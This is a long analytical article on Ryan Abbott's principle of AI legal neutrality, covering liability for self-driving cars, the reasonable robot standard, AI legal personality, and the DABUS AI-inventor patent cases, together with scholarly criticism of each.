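# AI Legal Neutrality: Ryan Abbott's Principle That Law Should Not Discriminate Between AI and People

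## What the principle says, and the objections to it as a general rule

AI legal neutrality is the principle that the law should not discriminate between the behaviour of artificial intelligence and that of people. Ryan Abbott, a law professor at the University of Surrey who is also a physician and a patent attorney, proposed it in *The Reasonable Robot* (2020), a book about tax, accidents, intellectual property and crime. He offers it to lawmakers as a starting point for regulating AI and defends it on the grounds that it would benefit people.

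Abbott argues that "the law should not discriminate between AI and human behavior". Machines now drive cars, read medical scans and write songs, but the rules for this work mostly date from a time when only people could do it. Those rules often treat people and machines differently even when they do the same thing. Abbott argues that equal treatment would help each area of law achieve its existing purpose. In a later interview, The Breaker's *AI challenges traditional concepts of human exceptionality*, Abbott said people would be better off if legal rules depended on the behaviour and not on whether a person or a machine was acting.

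### How present law tilts

Accident law leans against machines. It belongs to tort, the civil law of wrongs, which decides who must compensate whom for an injury. A driver who hits a pedestrian normally has to pay only for negligence, meaning conduct that falls below the care a reasonable person would take. A self-driving car is a commercial product, and so comes under product liability, the rules that make manufacturers and sellers answer for harm done by defective products. Those rules generally impose strict liability, which means that the injured person need not prove that anyone was careless. A machine that is safer than a human driver can therefore carry the heavier liability, as Abbott complained in another interview, BRINK's *Should AI be Treated the Same as Humans Legally?*

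Patent law also disadvantages AI. The United States and the United Kingdom accept only a human being as an inventor, so a company that leaves its inventing to AI may find that nobody can own the result. Abbott has contested this rule around the world in test cases that name an AI system, DABUS, as the inventor. Tax law, by contrast, favors machines. An employer owes payroll tax on a cashier's wages but not on the machine that could replace the cashier, which makes it profitable to automate some jobs that a person would do better. In criminal law, the state can prosecute a person for a harmful act, but if an autonomous system does the same thing, there may be nobody to punish.

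Lawmakers mostly did not plan these differences. In *“The Reasonable Robot” tackles AI’s impact on the economy, intellectual property rights, and more*, a summary for York University in Canada, Abbott describes them as unintentional preferences that result from laws written with people in mind.

### The limits Abbott sets

The principle is only a default. Lawmakers may depart from it "when there are good reasons for so doing", and Abbott adds that they must do so where neutrality would reduce transparency or accountability. Departures can favour either AI or people. Safety could justify using a machine for hazardous mining even if a human miner is more efficient. There could also be reasons to keep decisions over life and death with people, even if an AI is more efficient at finding and destroying military targets. Voting is a plainer case. Abbott would deny AI the vote because anyone who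 wanted to fix an election could build AI systems that vote for the chosen candidate.

Laws against discrimination exist primarily to ensure fairness to the people they protect, but they can also promote competition and efficiency. Abbott's principle draws on this secondary effect and, despite the word "discriminate", is not a moral rule of equal treatment. If a hospital turns down a good diagnostic system because of a quirk in the tax code, it wastes money and may harm patients, but it does not wrong the system.

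For the same reason, the book does not ask for AI rights or legal personality. Legal personality is the capacity to hold rights and duties in law, which people and companies have and AI systems do not. In 2017 a European Parliament report had already asked the European Commission to consider "electronic personality" as one way to deal with liability for harm caused by robots, and more than 150 AI experts opposed the idea in an open letter. Abbott thinks full personality, with all the rights of a human being, would clearly be inappropriate. He writes that a limited version with only obligations is conceivable but would also have drawbacks. It could encourage people to humanise AI and so trust it more than they should, and some might feel anxious about their own standing if the state appeared to treat machines as their equals.

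### Companies, and whether AI has interests

Abbott's argument about rights relies on a comparison with companies. A company can own property, make contracts and go to court because these powers make human commerce more efficient, not because it morally deserves them. Companies are members "of our legal community but not our moral community", and Abbott would treat AI the same way. If letting a driverless car hold its own insurance policy protected pedestrians better, a legislature could allow it, and the car would have no claim to any other rights.

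The comparison shows that the law can grant some legal capacities without granting others, since companies can incur debts and commit crimes but cannot marry or stand for office. But Abbott wrongly lists the Equal Protection Clause of the US Constitution among the protections that companies lack. The Supreme Court has applied the clause to companies since the 1880s. The error understates how far a legal status that began as a convenience can expand. Abbott recognises this danger elsewhere in the book. In *The Reasonable Robot Standard*, a largely favourable review, Michael Conklin (2020) points to a passage where Abbott links the criminal liability of corporations to the steady expansion of their rights.

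The comparison assumes that AI lacks humanlike consciousness and interests. Abbott stated this as fact in 2020, but it is now disputed, at least for future systems. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of legal person that discussions of AI often confuse. The law creates fictional persons, such as companies, and can abolish them. It merely recognises natural persons, whose rights rest on facts about what they are, such as their dignity. The paper argues that the law will become less coherent if it keeps classing every AI system as an object, and that the alternative is to treat some suitably advanced systems as persons. It doesn't follow that any existing system has interests, but the comparison with companies would fail for an AI that had the kind of nature on which natural persons' rights rest.

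Much of the principle would still hold if AI turned out to have feelings and interests of its own. Payroll tax distorts a firm's choice between a cashier and a machine whether or not the machine feels anything, and a pedestrian's injuries are the same either way. But the denial of rights to AI depends on the premise that it has no such interests. So does the rule that only benefit to people counts, since AI's interests would otherwise have to be counted too. Abbott's proposal for AI-made works also depends on this premise. He would give the copyright to the machine's owner, and told BRINK that a machine has no legal status and would not know or care what to do with property. A legal personality made up only of obligations would also seem much harsher if the AI bearing them had something to lose.

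Some recent proposals avoid the question. *How to Count AIs* (2026) recommends a company-like form, the "A-corp", to identify AI agents for legal purposes. It treats agents as pursuing goals in a purely behavioural sense and does not claim that they feel anything when a goal is thwarted. The kind of legal arrangements Abbott has in mind can evidently be made without that claim.

### Is the machine doing the same thing?

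The most thorough criticism of the principle came from an online symposium on Abbott's book, which the Cyber Security Research Center in Jerusalem held on 20 May 2021. The commentators were the law professors Ryan Calo and Carys Craig, the legal philosopher Jules Coleman, and Omri Rachum-Twaig and Ohad Somech of the Hebrew University, who spoke together. The *Jerusalem Review of Legal Studies* published papers from the symposium in June 2022, including Calo's *The Interesting Robot* and Abbott's response, *Rational Robots*.

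*The Relational Robot* (Craig, 2022) objects to Abbott's default of treating people and AI alike, calling it interesting but potentially dangerous. Abbott's method compares a person and a machine, finds that they do the same thing, and concludes that the same rule should apply. Craig considers this a false equivalence because it draws an analogy between isolated actors and ignores both the inherent differences between people and robots and the relations between them in society. Craig would instead call the law neutral between technologies when it pursues its aims consistently across them, even if that takes different rules. On this view, rights and responsibilities should follow from the relationships they shape and the social values they advance.

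Copyright, which Craig discusses alongside patents, illustrates the disagreement. Suppose a songwriter and an AI produce equally pleasant songs. Under Abbott's default, if one song gets protection, so should the other. Under Craig's approach, a lawmaker would have to decide what copyright is for before asking whether protecting AI-made songs would serve that purpose. It may well do so if the purpose is to produce more songs, but it may not if the purpose is to sustain human writers and their audiences.

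Abbott and Craig disagree less than Craig's language suggests, because Abbott also argues from the law's purposes. He told The Breaker that patents exist to benefit society by encouraging people to innovate and disclose, and that copyright exists to get more works made and distributed. They disagree about whether equal treatment is a reliable rule of thumb for achieving the law's purposes. Craig has the stronger argument on method, because one can't tell whether two acts are alike for legal purposes without first knowing what those purposes are. Abbott's answers in particular areas may still be right.

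Other writers had doubted the likeness between AI and people before the book appeared. Calo (2015) argued that robotics would prove "exceptional", meaning it would force systematic changes to law and legal institutions, because robots can do physical harm, accomplish tasks in ways nobody can anticipate, and blur the line between person and instrument. Jack Balkin's response to Calo, *The Path of Robotics Law* (2015), described a "substitution effect", in which people substitute robots for humans only in certain ways and for certain purposes, and may treat the same robot as a person in one setting and an object in the next. If Balkin is right, the like-for-like swap that neutrality presupposes is uncommon. Abbott partly concedes this, saying that the productivity of a doctor and of a diagnostic AI is often hard to compare one to one.

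Agency law, which governs when one party's acts bind another, has had a similar debate for years. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) describes both sides. Fischer argued, much as Abbott does, that the law should treat a computer and a human agent alike when a business uses them in the same way. Bellia replied that a bot with real authority would make the relationship unrecognisable as one of principal and agent, and the apparent consensus today is that AI systems cannot be agents under the common law. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) criticises legal scholars for applying a "duck test", because software that looks and acts like an agent is not necessarily an agent in law. When a customer brought a claim against Air Canada over its website chatbot, the airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. Abbott's principle does not support that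 defence, since it denies AI legal personality and, for driverless cars, he would make the manufacturer pay. Still, talking about what "the AI" did can draw attention away from the company that used it.

There is also a technical difficulty, because an employer is liable for an employee's tort only if the employee has committed one, and an AI system cannot commit a tort unless it has a legal duty to breach. One solution is to give AI agents such duties. The alternative is for courts and legislatures to map the machine's acts onto human acts. *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* (2025), from the Institute for Law & AI, calls this the Fictive Approach and warns that it may hide significant differences between the two. Abbott wants to judge the act without giving the actor legal personality, which invites this kind of mapping. It will do little harm where the act is running a red light,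 but much more where the legal test depends on what someone intended.

### What the comparison leaves out

Even a sound comparison between person and machine would settle only some of the questions that AI raises for regulators. Abbott notes in the book's introduction that countries disagree about state surveillance with AI, who owns the personal data that AI needs, and when people have a right to an explanation of an automated decision. Asking how the law would treat a human who did the same thing does not help much with any of these issues, because AI can do things no human could, such as watch a whole city at once.

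*Superintelligence and Law* (2026) extends the doubt to more capable systems. Legal rules often refer to distinctively human traits, and the paper mentions the "reasonable robot" as one way to adapt them to AI agents. But it argues that it is not obvious that AI agents that comply with human law would behave in generally prosocial ways. This is a reason not to treat neutrality as a complete policy for AI, though Abbott never claimed it was one.

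Conklin's objection concerns the boundary between AI and ordinary equipment. The book defines AI as any algorithm or machine that can complete tasks that would otherwise require cognition. Conklin points out that Abbott's worry about lost tax revenue would apply equally to chainsaws, word processors and cars, all of which displaced workers from particular jobs. This is a fair criticism of the label, at least in tax, where the real contrast is between labour and capital. Abbott comes close to accepting it when he says that similar considerations apply to other automation technologies.

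The justification of the principle is also open to dispute. Abbott presents neutrality as good policy, judged by its benefit to people, but the choice of that measure is a moral one and needs a defence. Some would reserve inventorship for humans in order to promote human activity. Abbott told The Breaker that this is "simply not right", because patents exist to benefit society and not inventors. But someone who thinks a society is better simply because people still invent things in it can accept that purpose and still disagree with Abbott about what counts as a benefit.

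### What the default decides

Abbott anticipated the objection that a rule with so many exceptions is hardly a rule. In the book's last chapter, *Alternative Perspectives on AI Legal Neutrality* (2020), he maintains that lawmakers can apply the principle coherently even though it allows different treatment and will sometimes conflict with other regulatory goals. He also argues that the principle matters whether or not AI comes to outperform people at everything, and that lawmakers would not want to hold AI back for protectionist reasons.

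That last remark rules out protecting workers' incomes as a good reason for treating AI and people differently. A taxi drivers' association, for example, could not defend a ban on safer driverless cars by pointing to its members' incomes. The default also counts against differences that nobody chose. No legislature set out to subsidise the replacement of cashiers, so once somebody shows that payroll tax has this effect, there is no considered reason for the difference, and a presumption of neutrality is enough to put the rule in question.

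When the law treats AI and people differently on purpose, Abbott's default of equal treatment plays little part in the argument. Defenders of the human-inventor rule have a reason for it, which Abbott thinks is a bad one, so the two sides end up arguing about what patents are for. The default still affects who has the burden of persuasion. Abbott's wording places it on whoever wants unequal treatment, while Craig would place it on anyone, on either side, who proposes a rule without tying it to the law's aims. The two approaches might reach the same result when there is good evidence, but often there is little. If nobody can tell whether copyright in machine-made songs would leave the public better off, Abbott's default grants it, and Craig's approach would probably wait for evidence.

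Abbott also does not say how strong a reason must be to justify treating AI and people differently. In equality law, US courts demand a compelling justification for a statute that classifies people by race, but only a rational one for most economic regulation. Under the lenient standard, nearly every existing rule about AI would survive, because there is always some rational ground for treating a machine differently. A strict standard would require legislatures to justify with evidence even the rule that an inventor must be human. Abbott's own exceptions, for dangerous work, lethal force and elections, all rest on weighty reasons, which suggests that he has a fairly demanding standard in mind.

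Neutrality also doesn't specify what the equal treatment should be. A government could make the tax system neutral by cutting taxes on wages or by raising them on capital, and Abbott discusses both. In accident law, he would hold machines to the human standard at first, then hold people to the machine standard once machines are much safer drivers.

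## Accidents: negligence and the reasonable robot standard

Suppose a child runs into the road 150 feet ahead of a car traveling at 40 miles an hour, and the car hits the child. Abbott (2018) used this accident in *The Reasonable Computer* to argue for two changes to tort law that reappear in the book. The law would first judge machines by the human standard, and later judge people by the machine standard.

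### One accident, two sets of rules

If a person was driving, the child's family must prove that the driver's negligence caused the injury. The driver pays if a reasonable person would have stopped in time; otherwise, the family bears the loss.

If the car was driving itself, the family would probably sue the manufacturer under product liability. Even under strict liability, the family must normally prove that the car was defective and that the defect caused the injury, so the manufacturer does not pay for every accident. A sensor that left the factory misaligned is a manufacturing defect, and liability for it really is strict. The child's case is more likely to depend on the car's design, because the software may have worked as its engineers intended and still braked too late.

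In *Robot Ipsa Loquitur*, Casey (2019) calls strict product liability for design claims a "zombie regime" that scholars keep reviving. Courts in most US states ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and they weigh its costs against its benefits. This is close to asking whether the manufacturer was negligent, and Casey lists Abbott among the scholars who miss this. Abbott acknowledges that product law is more complicated than his summary, but his argument still relies on a sharp contrast between strict liability and negligence.

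The two tests still differ because courts compare the driver with a reasonable person in a negligence claim, but compare the car with a better car in a design claim. If a rival's software would have stopped the car in 100 feet at little extra cost, the family has a good design claim even though no human driver could have stopped in time. The law can therefore hold the machine to a higher standard than a person, but the difference is smaller than the word "strict" suggests.

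The family may also worry about having to find the fault in millions of lines of code, a fear Casey thinks is exaggerated. Under an old doctrine called *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), a court can infer fault from the circumstances of an accident, and self-driving cars record those circumstances in detail. California received reports of 86 accidents involving cars in autonomous mode between 2014 and September 2018. Investigators assigned blame in all of them without direct access to the software, and nearly always blamed a human.

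### Judging the machine by its act

Abbott's first proposal applies to machines that decide for themselves how to carry out a task. He illustrates it with three crane accidents. In the first, a human operator misjudges the drop-off point, drops a steel frame on a passer-by, and is liable in negligence. In the second, the crane tips over during normal use, and its maker is liable for a defective product. In the third, a computer running the crane drops the frame in the wrong place. Present law treats this like the crane that tipped over, but Abbott would treat it like the operator's mistake, because the computer was doing the operator's job and made the same error.

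For negligence to apply instead of strict liability, the supplier would have to prove, on the balance of probabilities, that the machine is safer on average than a person. The court would then ask whether the machine's act fell below the standard of a reasonable person, and would ignore how well the company had designed it. Ordinary product rules would still cover parts that don't do a person's job, such as the engine. Strict liability would return if a company predicted one death per 200 million miles and its cars actually killed someone every 50 million.

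The supplier would pay any damages, because a computer owns nothing and does not respond to the threat of a lawsuit. Abbott considered making the car's owner pay instead, but rejected this because manufacturers are best placed to improve safety and owners are among the most likely victims. He also prefers civil liability to punishing an AI for criminal harm.

In the child's case, the manufacturer of a car with a proven safety record would pay only if a reasonable human driver would have stopped. The family would have the same claim whether a person or a machine was driving. But suppose the car could normally stop in 100 feet, and a software fault delayed its braking so that it performed no better than a person. The manufacturer would owe nothing, even though its car should have prevented the injury. Under present law, the family could argue that the fault was a defect.

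Casey makes a related objection to a proposal by the tort scholar Mark Geistfeld, who would free manufacturers from design claims once their cars were twice as safe as conventional ones. By one estimate, horse-drawn vehicles in Chicago in 1916 had nearly seven times the fatality rate of the city's cars in 1997. A similar rule comparing cars with horse-drawn vehicles would long ago have excused carmakers from making cars safer. Abbott's proposal is less generous to suppliers, who stay liable whenever the machine drives worse than a reasonable person. Abbott would eventually compare machines with each other, so that a court could judge a self-driving Audi by the stopping distance of a self-driving Volvo. Until then, the human standard is too low for a machine that can drive much better than a person.

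### Does strict liability keep safer machines off the road?

Abbott accepts that strict liability gives manufacturers a stronger reason to improve their products, but he would weaken that incentive because he thinks getting machines that are safer than people into use matters more. For example, suppose human drivers cause one death per 100 million miles and machines cause one per billion. If each group drives ten billion miles, humans cause 100 deaths and machines cause 10, for a total of 110. Making the machines ten times safer would cut the total to 101, while replacing the human drivers with more of the original machines would cut it to 20.

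The example uses invented rates, and Conklin's review repeats it with approval. It shows that replacing a dangerous driver can save more lives than perfecting a safe one, but not that strict liability prevents the replacement. It also covers only the start of the transition. Once machines do all the driving, the remaining 20 deaths can fall only if the machines improve, and another tenfold improvement would cut them to two.

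Whether strict liability discourages replacing human drivers with machines depends on the total damages paid for each. Suppose damages are the same for every accident. Let *h* be the human accident rate per mile, *m* the machine's rate, and *n* the share of human accidents in which a court would find the driver negligent. Human drivers then pay in proportion to *h* × *n*. A manufacturer liable for every accident, a harsher rule than the real one, would pay in proportion to *m*. The manufacturer would pay more than human drivers only if *m*/*h* is greater than *n*.

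For a machine ten times safer than a person, *m*/*h* is 0.1, so its manufacturer would pay more under strict liability than human drivers pay under negligence only if those drivers were negligent in fewer than 10% of their accidents. But if a machine has 80% of the human accident rate and drivers are negligent in half of their accidents, its manufacturer would pay 60% more than the drivers it replaces. These figures are again only illustrative, but they suggest that Abbott's worry applies mainly to machines that are modestly safer than people. Abbott expects insurance for self-driving cars to become cheaper once they are significantly safer, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that liability will hold them back.

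Current data support the same conclusion. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in US cities, says its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 (Sataua 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). That makes *m*/*h* about 0.18. Even if Waymo paid for every such crash, it would pay for more crashes per mile than human drivers only if they were negligent in fewer than 18% of theirs. An independent study covered in TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) found a smaller advantage over about 50 million miles, with 1.28 crashes per million miles against 4.06 for human drivers, which puts the threshold at about 32%. Abbott cites a US government finding that 94% of crashes involve human error. Error is not always negligence, but it would be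 surprising if negligence were rare enough to fall below either threshold.

In practice, however, a driver with few assets and little insurance may pay only part of the damages a court awards, while a large company can pay in full. This makes human driving look cheaper than it is and could discourage a switch to machines even when they are much safer.

The law professor Simon Chesterman has remarked that the development of self-driving cars had not visibly slowed. Waymo now provides more than half a million rides a week, according to Sataua, and it built that business under existing liability rules. This counts against the idea that the rules are a serious barrier, although lighter liability might have brought the cars to more places sooner.

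### Who has wronged the child?

Abbott treats reducing accidents as the central aim of tort law. Many tort theorists start instead from corrective justice, the idea that someone who wrongs another person must repair the harm. Huberman (2020), in *Tort Law, Corrective Justice and the Problem of Autonomous-Machine-Caused Harm*, explains why machines that learn create a problem for this view. It may be impossible to trace the harm they cause to a careless act by the designer, the manufacturer or the user, so there seems to be no wrongdoer to repair it.

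Abbott's first proposal avoids this problem by judging the machine's act and making the supplier pay. A believer in corrective justice could object that a machine without legal duties cannot wrong anyone, and that the supplier may have been careful. But strict liability is also hard to justify on this view. Huberman explains it as a rule for activities that impose more risk than people normally accept from one another, and a car that is safer than a human driver does not obviously impose that much risk.

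*Just Strict Liability*, an article in the *Cardozo Law Review*, argues instead that people owe each other human attention when their actions could cause injury. A driver who uses driver-assistance software keeps control and can still give that attention, so negligence is the right test. Someone who sends out a driverless car has handed the task to a machine that cannot care about the people in its way. On this theory, that choice wrongs anyone the car injures, even if the car is efficient and low-risk, so strict liability should apply.

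This directly challenges neutrality because it makes the nature of the driver part of the wrong. The argument works better for dynamite, one of the article's other examples, than for cars. Dynamite can't change course when a child appears, but a self-driving car is built to detect the child and brake. The car lacks human concern, but it is not clear why that should matter more to a pedestrian than a lower chance of being hit.

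The case for strict liability is stronger on compensation. Abbott admits that his first proposal would make it harder for injured people to recover damages, but expects most people to prefer a lower risk of injury to better odds of compensation. People in general may have that preference before any accident happens, but it does not help the family of the injured child, who would bear the cost of a policy that benefits everyone else on the road. A legislature that wanted to encourage safer cars could subsidise them without weakening the family's claim. Abbott discusses one such subsidy, vouchers for buyers, but prefers negligence partly because it needs no public money.

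### Holding people to the machine's standard

Abbott considers the change for machines the less important of the two. In the book, Abbott predicts that self-driving cars will eventually cause so few accidents that the rule for them will hardly matter, and people will be the main danger on the road. Courts should then replace the reasonable person with what he calls the reasonable robot. (He proposes a similar change in patent law, where the use of AI would raise the standard for an invention.)

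In the child's case, the family would show that the same model of car, driven by software in the same conditions, stops in about 100 feet. The human driver had 150 feet and would therefore be liable, even if he or she had been alert and careful. Abbott argues that this test would be easier to apply than the current one, because an expert can measure what a machine would have done, while jurors have to imagine what a reasonable person would have done.

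One objection to the reasonable robot standard is that it would punish people for doing their best, but Abbott replies that the law already does this. In the English case *Vaughan v. Menlove* (1837), the court rejected the defendant's argument that a man of below-average intelligence should not have to meet the standard of an ordinary person. A driver with slow reflexes gets no allowance for them today, and once machines drive better than people, the reasonable robot standard would treat all human drivers the same way.

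The comparison is partly fair, but the old rule holds a minority to a standard that most people can meet. No human driver could meet the new standard, so its effect, as Abbott acknowledges, would be essentially strict liability for people. There is a good argument for making drivers pay for all the harm they cause when a safer alternative exists, but it would be simpler to make that argument openly than to call a careful driver negligent.

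Abbott would not apply the rule if no machine was available, if one was prohibitively expensive, or if there was some other overriding reason not to use one, such as a regulation requiring a human operator. These limits would exempt most drivers today. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo offers driverless rides in 15 metropolitan areas, so someone driving to work in a small town elsewhere does not have that option.

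A court could reach a similar result by keeping the reasonable person standard and deciding that a reasonable person would have let the machine drive. Abbott rejected this approach in 2018. He imagined a self-driving car that was ten times safer than a person in general but only half as safe on ice. A human driver who skidded on black ice might have done better than the machine, yet under this approach a court would hold her liable just for choosing to drive. Comparing her with the machine at the moment of the accident avoids this problem.

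Abbott's later comments are closer to the version he rejected. He told The Breaker that if a car had a superintelligent AI that never crashed, and its owner chose to drive and hurt someone, the choice to drive would probably be negligent. With a machine that never crashes, the two tests lead to the same result, so the change matters only for imperfect machines. He also said in the interview that people should remain free to drive, as long as they pay for any harm that results.

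Conklin says the reasonable robot standard would coerce people into adopting AI, and not only in cars. A doctor might be liable for missing a tumour on an X-ray that most doctors would also have missed, because an AI would have found it. Abbott accepts that insurance could make human driving unaffordable for many people, but he considers this better than a ban.

### One fault in every car

On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on a freeway near Burlingame, California. In a separate incident in San Francisco, a Waymo car tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. On 11 November the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from freeways, calling their operation there an "imminent hazard to public safety". Sataua reports that similar incidents in May had led to an earlier restriction and corrective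 measures, but that the cars kept entering construction zones. Waymo says the recent incidents caused no collisions or injuries. The order covers only California, but Potter notes that the company stopped freeway rides in all its markets.

If one person drives into a construction zone, the state might suspend that person's licence. Here it restricted a whole fleet. Three cars made the same mistake in one place, which suggests that shared software or map data caused it. If so, the broader restriction makes sense, because a fault in shared software can appear in thousands of cars on the same day, whereas one driver's bad habit endangers the people nearby. Shared software can also be corrected in every car with one update, which isn't possible with human drivers.

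This is a good reason to license and recall machines differently from people, as Abbott's default allows. It is less clearly a reason to change what an injured person must prove, because the child's injuries are the same whether the fault was in one car or ten thousand.

But shared faults expose two weaknesses in Abbott's first proposal. One is its reliance on averages. Bryan Reimer, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Sataua that Waymo's software and vehicles keep changing, which makes it hard to draw firm conclusions from miles driven by earlier versions. A company could prove that its cars had been safer than people for years and then install an update that made them worse. Courts would need evidence about the version driving at the time of the accident.

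The other weakness is that courts would judge only the machine's act. If a company knows that its cars keep entering construction zones and leaves them on the road, that decision may deserve the most blame, but courts would not consider it under this test. They could solve this by letting victims bring a separate claim for the company's own negligence, in addition to the claim about the car's driving.

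Ken Abraham and Cathy Sharkey argue in *Untangling AI Liability* (abstract on LexBlog) that courts should apply negligence, product liability, strict liability or special legislation to AI, depending on the application and the type of harm. Abbott would also keep several rules but choose between them by asking whether a machine has taken over a person's task. The Waymo incidents suggest that this question is too narrow, because the number of machines that share a fault also matters.

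### What legislatures have chosen

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly covers software and keeps liability without fault for defective products. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A manufacturer that proves its machine is safer than a person does not get a more lenient test. The directive instead makes defects easier to prove. A court must presume a defect if the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage. It can also presume one if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely. The manufacturer can rebut these presumptions. But the existence of a better product does not by itself prove a defect,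 which limits comparisons between one company's car and another's.

National law still governs claims against drivers and vehicle keepers, and in parts of Europe it makes the contrast that troubles Abbott much weaker. German law makes the keeper of a car liable for injuries arising from its operation without proof of fault, with few exceptions. French law compensates injured pedestrians in almost all cases. In both countries the child's family could expect compensation whether a person or a machine was driving. These laws are also neutral, but they achieve this by applying strict rules to everyone rather than by applying negligence to machines.

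The United Kingdom uses the human standard to decide which cars may drive themselves. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government's safety principles must aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". This standard is more demanding than the average crash rate, which includes drunk and distracted drivers. It is also closer to negligence law's reasonable person than Abbott's requirement that a machine be safer than people on average. As of June 2025, the government planned to implement the Act in full from the second half of 2027.

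The UK handles compensation under a different rule, set out in the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018. When an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer must pay the victim, who does not have to prove negligence or a defect. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, including the manufacturer. A court might still have to decide whether the car or the child caused the accident, and could reduce the payment if the child was partly to blame. Even so, Parliament has deliberately given a family whose child is hit by an automated car a stronger claim than a family whose child is hit by a careful human driver.

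## Patents: can an AI be an inventor?

The UK Parliament wrote its rules for self-driving cars with machines in mind, but patent statutes are mostly older, and their drafters assumed that every invention had a human inventor. Abbott's DABUS test cases, which began in 2018, have made courts decide how patent law applies when an invention has no human inventor.

### From inventor to owner

A patent gives its holder the exclusive right to use an invention for a limited time, usually 20 years. In return, the holder must publish an explanation that would let others make it. The invention must be new and useful, and it must not be obvious to people who work in the field.

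Who counts as the inventor matters because patent ownership starts with the inventor. Under the UK's Patents Act 1977, the inventor is the "actual deviser" of the invention and has the first claim to a patent. Somebody else can have a better claim only by tracing it back to the inventor. If a chemist at a drug company discovers a compound as part of her job, the law gives the invention to her employer, but she keeps the right to be named on the patent.

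Suppose instead that the company's AI finds the compound, and no employee contributes enough to count as an inventor. The compound is just as useful, but the company has no inventor from whom to acquire the patent rights.

### Abbott's argument

In *Request for Comments on Patenting Artificial Intelligence Inventions*, a submission to the US Patent and Trademark Office, Abbott (2019) proposed a way to close this gap. He focused mainly on AI-generated inventions, for which no human did what patent law requires of an inventor. Many inventions made with AI have a human inventor, such as a researcher who uses her judgment to pick the one good design out of thousands. But someone who merely asks an AI to solve a problem has not invented the solution, just as a manager who gives a problem to an engineer has not. A programmer who built a general problem-solver without knowing what problems it would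 solve has not invented the solution either.

Patents are supposed to encourage people to invent, disclose their inventions and turn them into products. A machine doesn't respond to these incentives, but the people who build, own and use it do. Being able to patent what it produces makes inventive AI more valuable, so they will invest more in it. If AI-generated inventions can't be patented, a company may keep them secret, give the work to human researchers who do it less well, or name as the inventor an employee who invented nothing. Siemens reported in 2019 that it could not seek patents on several AI-generated inventions because it could not identify a human inventor. Abbott thinks patent offices have probably granted patents on such inventions for decades because applicants did not mention the AI.

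Abbott would name the AI as the inventor and give the patent to the AI's owner, since an AI cannot own property. He points out that US courts once required an invention to come from a "flash of creative genius" rather than long experimentation, and that Congress abolished that requirement in 1952. Since then, how an inventor reached a result has not affected whether it deserves a patent. Abbott thinks that whether the inventor was a machine should not affect it either.

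There is little evidence for the incentive argument. Companies have invested heavily in AI for research even though the major patent offices refuse to accept AI inventors. CREATe (2022), a copyright research centre at the University of Glasgow, told the UK government that there was no evidence that new rights were needed, and that those who wanted them should have to prove the need. The government decided in June 2022 to leave patent law as it was.

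Abbott's argument that patents help turn inventions into products is stronger. An AI might find a promising drug in an afternoon, but testing it on patients takes years. Whether a person or an AI found the drug, a company may not pay for the trials if its rivals can copy it afterwards.

### The DABUS cases

Stephen Thaler, an American computer scientist, owns DABUS, short for "device for the autonomous bootstrapping of unified sentience". Thaler says that DABUS, by itself, invented a food container with a fractal surface and a light that flashes in a way meant to attract attention in an emergency. His patent applications name DABUS as the inventor. They are part of the Artificial Inventor Project, a set of test cases that Abbott leads and lawyers handle without charge.

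| Where | Outcome |
|---|---|
| South Africa | The patent office granted a patent naming DABUS in July 2021 |
| Australia | A judge ruled for Thaler in July 2021, but five judges reversed the ruling in April 2022 |
| European Patent Office | Its Legal Board of Appeal rejected DABUS as inventor in December 2021 |
| United States | A federal appeals court ruled against Thaler in August 2022 |
| United Kingdom | The Supreme Court ruled against Thaler in December 2023 |
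| Germany | The Federal Court of Justice required a human inventor in June 2024, but let Thaler name himself |
| Japan | The Intellectual Property High Court ruled against Thaler in January 2025 |
| Switzerland | The Federal Administrative Court rejected DABUS in June 2025, but let Thaler name himself |

South Africa's grant carries little weight as a precedent because its patent office checks only whether an application meets the formal requirements. Thaler won only one reasoned decision that an AI can be an inventor, from Justice Jonathan Beach of the Federal Court of Australia in *Thaler v Commissioner of Patents* (2021). Beach observed that "inventor", like "dishwasher", can describe a person or a thing, and that "computer" once meant a person who did calculations. The Australian statute did not define "inventor", and he found nothing in it that excluded machines. The statute's stated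 object is to promote economic wellbeing through innovation, and Beach, quoting Abbott at length, thought that refusing AI inventors would work against this.

Beach accepted that DABUS could not own or transfer a patent. But the statute allows a grant to anyone who "derives title to the invention from the inventor", and he held that the inventor need not have owned the invention first. He compared the invention to an animal's offspring, which belong to the animal's owner. Thaler owned and controlled DABUS, so he took possession of the invention as soon as the machine produced it.

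The UK Supreme Court unanimously took the opposite view in *Thaler v Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks* (2023). The UK statute lists everyone who can receive a patent and ends the list with the words "and to no other person". Everyone on the list is either the inventor or someone who claims through the inventor, and Lord Kitchin, writing for the court, held that the inventor must be a human being. Thaler therefore had nobody to claim through, and owning the machine gave him no right to a patent. Kitchin added that the appeal did not concern whether AI-generated advances ought to be patentable.

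The wording of the two statutes explains only part of the disagreement. In *Commissioner of Patents v Thaler* (2022), five judges of the Federal Court of Australia overturned Beach's ruling under the same Australian law. They held that every route to ownership begins with a human inventor, and suggested that Beach had started from a policy he found desirable and then treated it as the statute's purpose.

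The appeal judges have the better argument on ownership. Unlike a calf, which exists whether or not the law gives it an owner, a patent exists only because a statute creates it, so the statute must say who can have one. Beach's complaint about the result is harder to dismiss, because an invention that meets every other test may go unprotected. The appeal judges themselves thought the policy questions needed attention "with some urgency".

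### Did DABUS invent anything?

These rulings decided whom an applicant could name as inventor and whether Thaler could own the inventions. They did not establish that DABUS had invented the container or the beacon without human help.

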